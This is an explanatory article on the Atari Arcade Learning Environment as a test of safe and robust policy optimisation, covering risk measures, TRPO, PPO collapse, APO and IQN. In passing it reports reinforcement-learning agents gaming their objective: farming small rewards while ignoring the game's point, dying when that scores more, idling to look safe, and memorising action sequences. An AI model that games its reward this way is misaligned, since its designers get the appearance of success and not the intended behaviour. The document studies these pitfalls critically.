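# Atari games as a test of safe and robust policy optimisation

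## The Atari benchmark and why policy optimisation is tested on it

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets a computer program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues proposed using it to test general AI methods on many different games through one interface, with no game-specific knowledge built into the player. In 2015 a team at DeepMind showed that one algorithm, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), could reach human-level play in a large fraction of the games. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, have used the ALE as a standard test ever since.

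Policy optimisation is a family of reinforcement learning methods that directly adjust an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, in small steps so that the agent earns more reward. DQN instead learns to estimate what each action is worth and picks the action with the highest estimate. Most papers that test policy optimisation on Atari aim for a higher average score, but some also aim to improve worst-case performance. In *Absolute Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) report substantial gains in both worst-case and expected performance on simulated robots and Atari games, and name autonomous driving among the applications that need such reliability. Whether Atari results can support a claim about reliability depends on what the games measure.

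### The vocabulary, in one game

In Freeway the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the ALE, lists three actions for the game (do nothing, move up, move down) and a score of one point each time the chicken reaches the far side. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back down the road. Play stops when the clock runs out, after a little over two minutes.

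The agent is the program that plays. The state is the complete condition of the game at one instant, including the positions of the chicken and every car, the score and the clock. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, which here is 1 when the chicken arrives and 0 otherwise. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish.

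The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and even a value close to 1 can greatly shrink rewards that are only seconds away. Agents normally hold each action for four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so they decide 15 times a second. With γ = 0.99, a Freeway crossing ten seconds away therefore counts for 0.99 to the power 150, or about 0.22 of a point. With γ = 1, the return of a Freeway episode is the final score.

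Researchers usually train Atari agents to maximise the discounted sum of rewards but report the undiscounted score. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents tend to do better when trained this way. Many implementations also clip every reward to between −1 and 1 during training. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Clipping therefore changes the objective in games with both large and small rewards, though not in Freeway. These differences matter when a method has a mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee applies to the return the method optimises rather than the reported score.

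Policy optimisation tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes a policy might produce. The policy is normally a neural network. The agent plays for a while, and the method then compares the return that followed each action with the policy's average return from the same position. If stepping out just behind a passing truck led to more crossings than usual, the update changes the network's weights to make that action more likely in that position. The agent then plays with the new weights, and the cycle repeats, typically for millions of steps.

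### What the emulator provides

The ALE sits between the agent and Stella, an emulator of the original console. The agent sends an action, the ALE passes it to Stella as a joystick movement, Stella advances the game, and the ALE returns what the agent is allowed to see. The full action set has 18 entries: nine joystick positions (including the centre), each with or without the fire button. By default, most games offer only the actions that have an effect, so Freeway has three. A recent option adds continuous joystick control.

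The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists three types of observation: the colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels, a greyscale version of it, or the console's 128 bytes of working memory. Those 128 bytes, plus some registers and timers, make up the entire state of the game. The screen shows less than this. For example, a single frame of Freeway does not show which way a car is moving, so Castro argues that researchers should treat the ALE as a partially observable problem, in which the agent must infer the state from what it sees. The usual remedy is to give the network the last four frames together.

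According to *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021), the ALE reads only two fixed memory addresses from the running game besides the picture, one for the score and one for the number of lives left. The change in score becomes the reward. The life count goes into a side channel called "info", which an experimenter can read but which doesn't affect the return.

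The emulator can also save a game's state and restore it later, so a program can try different actions from the same position and see what follows from each. Planning agents use this to look ahead, and researchers can use it to examine the possible continuations of a position instead of waiting for a bad one to occur.

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. Episodes differ only if the policy chooses actions at random or the experimenter adds noise, for instance through sticky actions, which make the emulator occasionally repeat the previous action. This affects every measurement of risk, because the spread of an agent's scores depends partly on the agent and partly on the experimental settings.

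### Ten episodes, one of them bad

Suppose a trained agent plays Freeway ten times and scores 30, 31, 30, 29, 30, 10, 32, 30, 28 and 30. Something went wrong in the sixth episode. Perhaps the chicken kept walking into the same lane of cars for a while.

The mean is 28, which is lower than the agent's score in eight of its ten episodes. An agent that scored 28 in every episode would have the same mean.

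The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The bad episode lies 18 points below the mean and contributes 324, and the other nine together contribute 46. Dividing the total of 370 by ten gives a variance of 37 squared points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 6.1 points. (Dividing by nine, the usual correction for a sample, gives a variance of 41.1.) One weakness of variance as a measure of danger is that it treats unusually high scores the same as unusually low ones. If the sixth episode had scored 50 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 32 and the variance would still be 37.

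The 20% quantile is the smallest score such that at least 20% of the episodes score at or below it. Sorted, the scores are 10, 28, 29, 30, 30, 30, 30, 30, 31, 32, so the 20% quantile is 28 and the 10% quantile is 10. Software may define quantiles differently, so the convention is worth checking. By default, the Python library NumPy interpolates between neighbouring scores and returns 26.2 for the 10% quantile of this list, which largely hides the disastrous score of 10.

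Zhao and colleagues use a closely related concept, the lower probability bound, which is a value that the return reaches or exceeds with at least a stated probability. In this sample, 28 is a lower bound for a probability of 90% because nine episodes in ten reach it, but the bound does not indicate how low the return falls in the remaining tenth.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging only the worst outcomes. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, which here are 10 and 28, so it is 19. The CVaR at 10% is 10. The table shows how each statistic changes if the bad episode gets worse.

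| Statistic | Bad episode scores 10 | Bad episode scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28 | 27 |
| Variance | 37 | 82 |
| Median (50% quantile) | 30 | 30 |
| 20% quantile | 28 | 28 |
| CVaR at 20% | 19 | 14 |
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | 0 |

The median and the 20% quantile do not change. CVaR does, but estimating it takes many episodes. With only ten, the CVaR at 5% is just the lowest score, because 5% of ten episodes is less than one episode. Worse, an agent that fails in one episode out of twenty has about a 60% chance of completing ten episodes without a failure.

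### Four claims behind two words

Authors use "safe" and "robust" for at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them is often worthless for another.

Some mean that no update leaves the policy worse than it was. Trust-region methods, which limit how far one update may move the policy, come from this concern. "Worse" here means a lower expected return, so an update that turned a steady 27 in every episode into the ten scores above would count as an improvement, because it raises the mean from 27 to 28.

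Others mean that bad episodes are rare, or mild when they do happen. This is a claim about the whole distribution of returns from one trained policy, so quantiles and CVaR are the natural evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues aim for this property, and they observe that raising the expected return gives no control over any individual episode.

On a stricter reading, an agent is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. Giacobbe and Kroening call such claims safety properties, and one of theirs for Freeway is that the duck, which the Farama Foundation calls a chicken, avoids cars. A single violation refutes such a claim, however high the agent's average return. Returns are therefore poor evidence that the property holds. An agent could score 30 in every episode and still collide with a car each time, because a collision only delays it briefly. A chicken that never leaves the kerb satisfies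 the property but scores nothing.

Finally, some authors use "robust" to mean that performance survives a change to the game, such as slightly altered pixels, a new colour for the cars or different traffic. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many of the games in a form that is easy to edit. They found that agents trained on the originals with PPO, a widely used policy optimisation method, systematically lost performance on modified versions, including versions that made the game simpler. Consistent scores on the unmodified game don't rule this out, because an agent may score consistently by using a narrow routine that can fail when the game changes.

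Papers also use "robust" in different senses. Zhao and colleagues reserve "robust" reinforcement learning for methods that cope with differences between environments, and note that these methods don't improve reliability within a single environment. Castro wants methods that are robust to their hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher fixes before training starts. A method that is robust in Castro's sense can still produce an unsafe agent, such as one that walks in front of a car.

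### Why researchers choose Atari

Machado and colleagues give three general reasons for using the ALE: the games are varied, they are interesting and challenging for people, and somebody else designed them. The standard set has about 60 games, which make different demands on an agent. Pong requires quick reactions, Skiing has long delays between an action and its consequence, and Montezuma's Revenge gives rewards very rarely. If a method steadies an agent in only one sort of game, the results will probably show it, provided that the author reports each game separately.

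Independent test design matters more for safety claims than for most other claims. A researcher who invents both a method and the task that tests it can unintentionally build a task that suits the method. Professional designers made the Atari games for human enjoyment, decades before researchers used them to test trust-region methods. Castro adds that independent design helps to avoid faulty reward functions, which agents exploit. However, Machado and colleagues report that in some games an agent can still maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. The experimenter's choices can also still affect the results. Castro compared DQN with a later algorithm, Rainbow, on different subsets of the games and found that the ranking could change dramatically.

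Another reason to test on Atari is that an agent's failures do no damage and the emulator runs far faster than real time. Delfosse and colleagues measured up to 280,000 and 360,000 steps a second for the two fastest conventional ways of running the games, on a machine with 128 processor cores, and at least a million for their own rebuilt versions on one graphics card. This speed is a strong reason to use Atari to study rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in a thousand episodes takes thousands of episodes to study. Training on the full suite still takes a lot of computation. A training run traditionally lasts 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play at normal speed, and a thorough comparison requires several runs on each of 57 games.

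Atari's discrete actions also make policy updates easier to test. The policy outputs at most 18 probabilities, so anyone can see how an update changed each one, and a program can try every possible action. Looking three decisions ahead involves 27 action sequences in Freeway, which has three actions, and 5,832 in a game with the full set of 18. An emulator can still manage that many, whereas a robot arm with continuous joints has no finite list of actions to try. Zhao and colleagues used robots for most of their continuous-control tests and Atari to show that their method carries over to discrete actions.

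The last reason to use Atari is that many results have already been published. Giacobbe and Kroening, for example, collected 29 leading Atari algorithms and kept the best of those with downloadable trained agents. Anyone who proposes a new policy optimisation method can compare it with code that hundreds of others have run, on games that reviewers know. The comparison is valid only if the settings match, and papers often use different ones.

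### What the score leaves out

Atari is not a model of a dangerous environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a bridge between toy grid-worlds and real robots, and notes that nobody chose it for a perfect likeness to the physical world. A more specific problem for safety work is that the standard interface provides a single number for success but no measure of harm.

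Losing a life is the closest thing in Atari games to an injury, though nobody is hurt. It carries no penalty of its own, and the agent loses only the points it would have gone on to earn. Machado and colleagues note that agents often struggle to learn the significance of a life when episodes end only at game over. If dying at a certain moment leads to more points overall, a score-maximising agent should die, and one that does so is working as specified. A tester can build a crude cost function by counting every lost life, but it would record nothing in Freeway, which has no lives.

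Giacobbe and Kroening filled the gap by writing their own 43 definitions of unsafe states across some 30 games, a choice they call highly subjective. For example, one property treats every failure to bowl a strike in Bowling as a safety violation, which amounts to demanding near-perfect play. Another forbids the player to overheat a gun in Assault, which is much closer to what an engineer would recognise as a safety limit. Both are legitimate tests of whether an agent can keep to a rule.

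An agent that does nothing can also appear safe. Bellemare and colleagues already pointed to games in which refusing to play scores better than a learning agent does. In Tennis, according to the Farama Foundation, the game stays frozen until the player presses fire, with no reward and no end to the episode. An agent that never serves therefore scores 0 every time, however long the experimenter lets the episode run. Its scores have zero variance and a better CVaR than those of any agent that plays and sometimes loses, because lost points count as negative reward. Anyone who treats a low spread as a sign of reliability should also check the mean score and, preferably, a recording of the play.

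Other benchmarks record harm separately from reward. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each step produces a reward for progress and a separate cost for contact with a hazard. The agent must maximise expected return while keeping expected total cost below a fixed limit, and researchers can report both numbers. They cannot do this with Atari scores alone, because a score combines harm and progress in one number and omits any harm that doesn't affect it.

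This advantage is limited. A limit on expected cost constrains only the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still have an occasional terrible episode, like the agent with the ten scores above. Safety researchers also designed those hazards, so these benchmarks lack the independence that makes Atari attractive. A benchmark with explicit costs is still the better starting point for a claim that an agent avoids unsafe states, but Atari works reasonably well for a claim about the spread of returns, as long as the author does not call a low score an accident.

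### How widely researchers use it in 2025 and 2026

The ALE is still the most used reinforcement learning benchmark, or close to it. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) found that it was by far the most used of those listed on the website Papers with Code, and that the number of publications was rising. Castro described it as one of the most used in October 2025, and *JAXtari* again ranked it first a year later. *OCAtari* and *JAXtari* come from a group that builds Atari tools and so has some interest in the benchmark's popularity, but Castro's description is consistent with their findings.

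Castro reports a general sense that the Atari benchmark is saturated, because gains in average score have become hard to find and some agents exceed human scores after less than two hours of game experience. Castro recommends that researchers use the games to understand how agents learn and fail, and that they look at results game by game. This is sensible advice for work on reliability, because once most methods reach a good average, the interesting differences between them are likely to be in the bad episodes and training runs.

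Much current use of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is not set up to find rare failures or worst-case performance. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2025, is a fair example. It relies mainly on Atari-10, a subset of ten games whose results correlate at over 90% with those of the full suite, adds a check on the full suite, and trains each agent three times. Three runs support a rough comparison of averages, but they are too few to show how often training fails if it fails one time in twenty. A subset chosen to predict average performance also need not predict the worst performance.

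Researchers have also found new uses for the games. *Physical Atari* (2026) presents a platform for real-time learning on robots, and *AtariBench* (2026) uses the ALE to test vision-language models, which take in both images and text. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed over 2,000 publications from the wider field and describe a split between environments built around large language models and environments for more specialised skills. They also complain that researchers often pick an environment because it is popular rather than because it suits the task.

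## What safe and robust policy optimisation methods promise

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) has a theorem guaranteeing that the average return never falls from one update to the next. Absolute Policy Optimization (APO), from Zhao and colleagues, has a theorem about a value that most individual returns should exceed. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has neither guarantee. Both theorems apply to idealised algorithms whose updates are too small to be practical, so the versions people run on Atari are approximations. Claims about defences against altered observations are separate and need their own tests.

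### TRPO: a guarantee about the average

A policy optimisation method collects data with one policy and uses them to choose the next. If the new policy behaves very differently, it will reach states that the data hardly cover. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives an upper bound on the resulting error.

Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Adding up the advantages of the new policy's actions, over the states that the new policy visits, gives the exact change in J. The data come from states that the old policy visited, so TRPO uses those instead:

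$$L(\pi_{new}) = J(\pi_{old}) + \sum_s \rho_{old}(s) \sum_a \pi_{new}(a|s)\, A_{old}(s,a)$$

Here ρ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. L is a surrogate, a stand-in for J that the agent can estimate from its data. In Freeway, a chicken that sets off sooner meets the cars in different positions, and L ignores that. The theorem limits the damage:

$$J(\pi_{new}) \ge L(\pi_{new}) - C\, D_{KL}^{max}, \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

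The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. D_KL^max is its value in the state where the two policies differ most. The factor ε is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. The penalty grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because one changed action can affect everything that follows.

In the proof, the two policies play side by side and choose the same action as often as possible. L already accounts for their first disagreement, so its error comes only from later ones. The error therefore shrinks with the square of the probability that they disagree, and the KL divergence is at least as large as that square.

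Monotonic improvement follows if an algorithm chooses the policy with the highest right-hand side. Keeping the old policy is always an option, and it makes the divergence zero and the right-hand side equal to J(π_old). The chosen policy must therefore reach at least J(π_old).

The problem is that C can be very large. In Freeway with γ = 0.99, if no action changes the expected return by more than one point, then ε = 1 and C is 39,600. To keep the penalty below a tenth of a point, the KL divergence must stay below about 0.0000025 in every state. A policy that chooses between two equally likely actions could then raise the probability of one from 50% to only about 50.1%.

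Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the divergence, applied the limit to the average over visited states instead of the maximum, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages. For simulated robots they set δ to 0.01, which lets an action's probability move from 50% to about 57%. They could test the maximum version only on cart-pole, a simple balancing task, where it learned a little more slowly.

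Later theory brought the guarantee closer to this practice. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, which appeared in 2016, derived an improvement bound from the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) then gave a limit on how much a step of size δ can hurt:

$$J(\pi_{new}) - J(\pi_{old}) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

In this formula, ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound permits the discounted return to fall by 1,400 points. An agent that scored a point at every decision would have a discounted return of only 100, so the bound rules out nothing at these settings. TRPO usually improves steadily in experiments, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

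The original Atari results are weak evidence on this point. Schulman and colleagues trained each of two variants once on each of seven games, and noted that performance varied substantially between runs. On Breakout, one variant scored 10.8 and the other, which restored saved emulator states to try several actions from each, scored 34.2.

### PPO: clipping instead of a limit

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted similar reliability from ordinary gradient steps. Their method works with the ratio r between the new and old probabilities of an action that the agent took, and maximises the average of

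$$\min\big(r A,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\, A\big)$$

where A is the estimated advantage and c is the clip range, typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

Suppose the old policy moved up in some position with probability 0.5, and this turned out better than average. The objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that, so this sample doesn't push the probability any higher. If moving up turned out worse than average, the objective stops rewarding decreases below 0.4. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum ensures that the sample still pushes it back.

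Schulman and colleagues correctly call PPO's clipped objective a lower bound, but it bounds the unclipped surrogate, while TRPO's theorem bounds the expected return itself. The unclipped surrogate can overestimate the return, and PPO subtracts nothing for that error. Clipping also applies to each sample separately. It removes the incentive to push an action's probability further, but updates from other samples can still push it, because the same network computes the probabilities of all actions.

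Clipping greatly improved scores on seven simulated robot tasks in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (Schulman et al., 2017). On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the average was −0.39 with no limit on the update, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty. The paper also compares PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 games, but over the last 100 episodes it led in only 19, while ACER led in 28. These results don't measure how often an update made the policy worse.

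The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that PPO "does not make the policy update mathematically safe" and can fail because of wrong advantages, poor value estimates, badly scaled rewards, or too many passes over old data. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) describes the theory of PPO as still largely open and offers a convergence analysis. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) is a more recent attempt. Convergence does not guarantee monotonic improvement, since a method can get much worse before it settles on a good policy.

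A method can use less computation and still guarantee monotonic improvement. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, 2023) keeps this guarantee without an explicit trust region by limiting the largest advantage-weighted ratio. The 2015 bound is still a common starting point for new methods, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the theory to language models.

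### How PPO collapses on Atari

Without this guarantee, an agent can learn to play a game and then lose the ability. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, trained PPO agents on six Atari games, with five random seeds for each setting, and found that performance collapsed in this way in three of the games.

The researchers tracked the feature rank of the policy network's last hidden layer, whose outputs summarise the screen. Feature rank is the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in those outputs. A high rank means the network can represent many differences between states. The rank declined in five of the six games. Where it collapsed completely, most of the layer's neurons were permanently inactive, and the agent chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state.

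PPO normally makes several passes over each batch of data. More passes made the collapse happen sooner, but with long enough training it happened at every setting tested. The agents didn't recover, because the damaged networks had also become worse at learning anything new.

Clipping is meant to keep each update small, so it should have slowed this down. Near the collapse, however, the probability ratios went far outside the clip range. Moalla and colleagues explain this with a toy network that has one working neuron and two input states, x and y. Because both states share the neuron, any update for y also changes the policy in x. Once the ratio in x reaches the limit, clipping stops the updates from x, but updates from y keep pushing that ratio further. In a healthy network, different states use different combinations of neurons, so their updates interfere less and clipping maintains the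 trust region better.

Proximal Feature Optimization penalises updates that change the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons too much. It eliminated the collapse on Phoenix and NameThisGame and raised the lowest returns. Sharing most of the network between the policy and the value estimate also helped in these two games, but made things worse in Gravitar, where rewards are rare.

These experiments show that PPO can collapse on Atari, but not how often typical runs collapse. Moalla and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, whereas many implementations reduce it during training, and they used small networks without normalisation layers. They also tried their remedies on the games with the worst collapses. Even so, anyone testing PPO should keep each run's whole learning curve and evaluate the final policy, because reporting the best saved policy instead would hide a collapse. Logging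 the feature rank and the ratios outside the clip range adds little overhead and can help explain a failure.

Later work has found related failures elsewhere. In *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026), adjusting the strength of a KL penalty did not stop PPO from collapsing on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the loss of learning ability to a shrinking spread of actions in agents with continuous controls. Atari agents with discrete actions have no such spread parameter, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

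### APO: a guarantee about individual returns

TRPO's guarantee covers only the average return. Zhao and colleagues instead wanted to raise B, a lower probability bound on the return R of a single episode. APO uses

$$B = J - kV$$

where J is the mean return, V is its variance and k is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. Setting k to zero recovers TRPO's objective.

The link to probability is the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which Zhao and colleagues call Selberg's inequality. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Let X = J − R be the shortfall of an episode, which has mean 0 and variance V. For any t > 0 and u ≥ 0,

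$$P(X \ge t) \le \frac{E[(X+u)^2]}{(t+u)^2} = \frac{V+u^2}{(t+u)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at u = V/t, where it equals V/(V + t²). Setting t = kV gives 1/(1 + k²V), and so

$$P(R \ge J - kV) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{1+k^2V}$$

This probability depends on V, which changes with the policy. Zhao and colleagues wanted one confidence level for every policy. The probability on the right increases with V, so they replace V there with the smallest variance of any policy under consideration. The resulting statement is weaker but holds for all of them.

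The guarantee requires the minimum variance across policies to be greater than zero, and there is good reason to doubt this in Atari. A Freeway policy that never leaves the kerb scores 0 every time, so it has zero variance, and a neural network can approximate that policy arbitrarily closely. As the minimum variance approaches zero, so does the guaranteed probability. With k = 7, the minimum would have to be at least 0.18 for a confidence of 90%. Someone testing a finished agent can instead use an estimate of that agent's variance in the inequality, though the estimate adds error.

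To improve B, the algorithm needs a surrogate that it can estimate from the old policy's data. For J it uses a lower bound much like TRPO's. For V it needs an upper bound, and Zhao and colleagues build one by splitting the variance into two parts:

- the average variance of returns among episodes that begin in the same state
- the variance of the mean return between different starting states, which is zero if every game starts identically

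The bound on the first part depends on how much the squared advantages change, the KL divergence, and H, which limits how much the advantage of any single transition can change. The bound on the second part depends on how much the value of a state can change. Subtracting k times the two variance bounds from the bound on J gives a surrogate M.

The monotonic improvement theorem then repeats TRPO's argument with B in place of J. If each update chooses the policy with the highest M,

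$$B(\pi_{new}) \ge M(\pi_{new}) \ge M(\pi_{old}) = B(\pi_{old})$$

The first step holds if M is a lower bound on B. The second holds because the old policy is always available. The final equality holds because H, the KL divergence and the changes in value are all zero when the policy stays the same.

One step in the published proof does not hold in general. It replaces the average of the advantage times its change with the average advantage times H. Suppose the advantage is +1 or −1 with equal probability and changes by 0.5 in the direction of its sign. The product then averages 0.5, but the replacement gives zero. Using the absolute value of the advantage would repair this step and leave the rest of the argument intact, but the paper's formula for M doesn't use it.

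### What k = 7 means in practice

Zhao and colleagues used k = 7 in their experiments. For an agent with a mean return of 100 and a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2), this gives a cautious but informative bound of B = 100 − 7 × 4 = 72. At least 99.5% of episodes have a return of 72 or more.

If the variance is instead 400, a standard deviation of 20, B becomes 100 − 2,800 = −2,700. At least 99.99% of episodes score at or above this value, but in a game where scores can't be negative, every episode does. The Freeway agent with one bad episode in ten, whose mean was 28 and variance 37, would have a B of −231.

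The cause is a mismatch of units, since the mean is in points and the variance is in squared points. B lies 14 standard deviations below the mean in the first example and 140 below it in the second. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids the mismatch. At least 90% of returns lie above the mean minus three standard deviations, whatever the distribution, and this bound is 94 for the first agent and 40 for the second.

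Rescaling the score also changes what k means. If a designer multiplied every score by ten, the mean would grow tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, so k = 7 would act like k = 70 on the old scale. This can reverse a comparison between two policies:

| Policy | Mean | Variance | B with k = 7 | B after dividing scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 4 | 72 | 9.72 |
| Y | 90 | 1 | 83 | 8.93 |

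Policy Y is better on the original scale and policy X on the new one, although both play exactly as before. Scores differ enormously in size between Atari games, so the same k produces very different amounts of caution. A tester should report k together with any clipping or scaling of the rewards, and remember that J and V describe the discounted return.

A rising B doesn't mean the worst episode is improving, either. Suppose a policy scores 98 or 102 with equal probability, so that B is 72. After an update, it scores 100 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and 60 in the other. The mean is now 99.96 and the variance about 1.6, so B rises to about 89 while the worst score falls from 98 to 60. Under the theorem, this update is an improvement. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% would also rise, from 98 to 99.2, because one failure in 1,000 has little weight in the worst 5%.

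### From the theorem to the algorithm

The APO program that played Atari differs from the idealised algorithm in several ways.

| In the theorem | In the program | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for KL divergence | A limit of 0.02 on the average divergence | Allows larger steps, but M is no longer a proven lower bound on B |
| Maxima over all states | Averages over states in the data | A large change in a rare state has little influence |
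| H depends on the change in policy | H is a fixed number that the experimenter tunes | M no longer equals B at the old policy |
| A constant for the starting states equals 1 | The experimenter tunes it | k alone no longer sets the weight on variance |

Using a fixed H undermines the theorem even if the chosen value is large enough to be a valid limit. With γ = 0.99, k = 7 and H = 0.1, M is about 3.5 below B at the old policy, so an update could increase M while reducing B by up to about 3.5. If the chosen value is too small, M may not be a lower bound.

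Zhao and colleagues made these changes because the theoretical penalties lead to very small steps, as in TRPO, and because the averages gave more stable training. They tested the fixed H on one Atari game, Riverraid, and one robot task, and in both it reached a higher final reward than an H calculated from the data. They also varied k on Riverraid. A moderate value worked best, because a very small k gave little control over bad returns and a very large one made the agent too conservative.

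A variant called Proximal Absolute Policy Optimization takes several gradient steps per batch and stops when the average KL divergence passes the limit. Zhao and colleagues tested it on simulated robots but not on Atari.

Practical algorithms normally depart from their theory, and TRPO does too. When they do, the theorem isn't evidence about a trained agent, so the evidence has to come from the agent's scores. Zhao and colleagues report that APO had the best worst-case results in more Atari games than any of its three competitors.

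### Other ways to penalise risk

Subtracting a multiple of the variance is an old idea. Zhao and colleagues cite a variance-penalised method that Jain and colleagues published in 2021. APO adds the trust-region surrogate and the theorem about monotonic improvement.

Because variance also counts unusually good episodes, such objectives can prefer a much worse agent. For example, an agent might score 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 150 in the tenth, when it finds a bonus. Its mean is 105 and its variance is 225, so with k = 7 its B is 105 − 7 × 225 = −1,470. An agent that scores 50 every time has a B of 50 and ranks higher, even though the first agent never scores below 100. CVaR avoids this problem because it averages only the worst episodes.

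Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues tried CVaR on Atari in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their method, IQN, extends the Deep Q-Network, so it is not a policy optimisation method. The network receives the screen and a number τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the τ-quantile of the return for each action. With τ = 0.5 it estimates the median return, and with τ = 0.05 a bad outcome.

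An ordinary agent averages these estimates over values of τ drawn from the whole range and takes the action with the highest average. To make the agent cautious, the experimenter only needs to narrow that range to 0–0.1. The average then covers the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, so it estimates the CVaR at 10%.

Dabney and colleagues compared several attitudes to risk on six games. Cautious agents did much better than risk-neutral ones on Asterix and Assault, but the cautious agent that used CVaR did somewhat worse than the neutral one on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking agent did clearly worse than the neutral one on three games. Dabney and colleagues suggest that caution may keep an agent alive for longer, which often leads to more points.

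However, Dabney and colleagues reported average scores, so their experiment shows whether caution helps the mean, but not whether it improved the worst 10% of episodes. Their well-known results on 57 games come from the risk-neutral version. They also did not establish whether training with a distorted average converges, so IQN has no counterpart to APO's theorem.

Choosing each action by CVaR does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole game, because it ignores what has already happened. Suppose the worst 10% of an agent's episodes are exactly those in which it loses a life in the first few seconds. After such a start, every possible ending counts towards the CVaR of the whole game, so the agent should maximise its average return from there. After a good start, it only needs to avoid dropping into the worst 10%. IQN instead focuses on the worst 10% of what could still happen in both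 situations.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains that the best policy for the CVaR of a whole episode can depend on the past as well as the current state. One solution is for the agent to carry extra information through the episode. The algorithm in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) tracks a changing risk level alongside the state, and the paper presents this as a correction to IQN.

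In *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023), IQN missed the policy with the best CVaR on a small grid task, while a method designed for whole-episode risk found it. On a modified Mountain Car task, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, that method's advantage shrank when the experimenters made the task less risky. Atari games are much larger than either task, and these results don't show how much the problem would affect an agent's performance in them.

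## Choosing randomness, episode length and games

An experimenter has to choose about a dozen settings before an agent plays its first game, and several of them can create or remove bad episodes even if the agent stays the same. The first is whether the game contains any randomness.

### Memorised play

The original games contain no randomness, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the action sequences it has tried and the points each earned. It replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one.

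They trained the Brute on five games for 50 million frames, first without randomness and then with sticky actions, where each frame had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. The table compares its average scores with those of DQN.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
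| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by more than 60% in every game, while DQN's never fell by more than 11%. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

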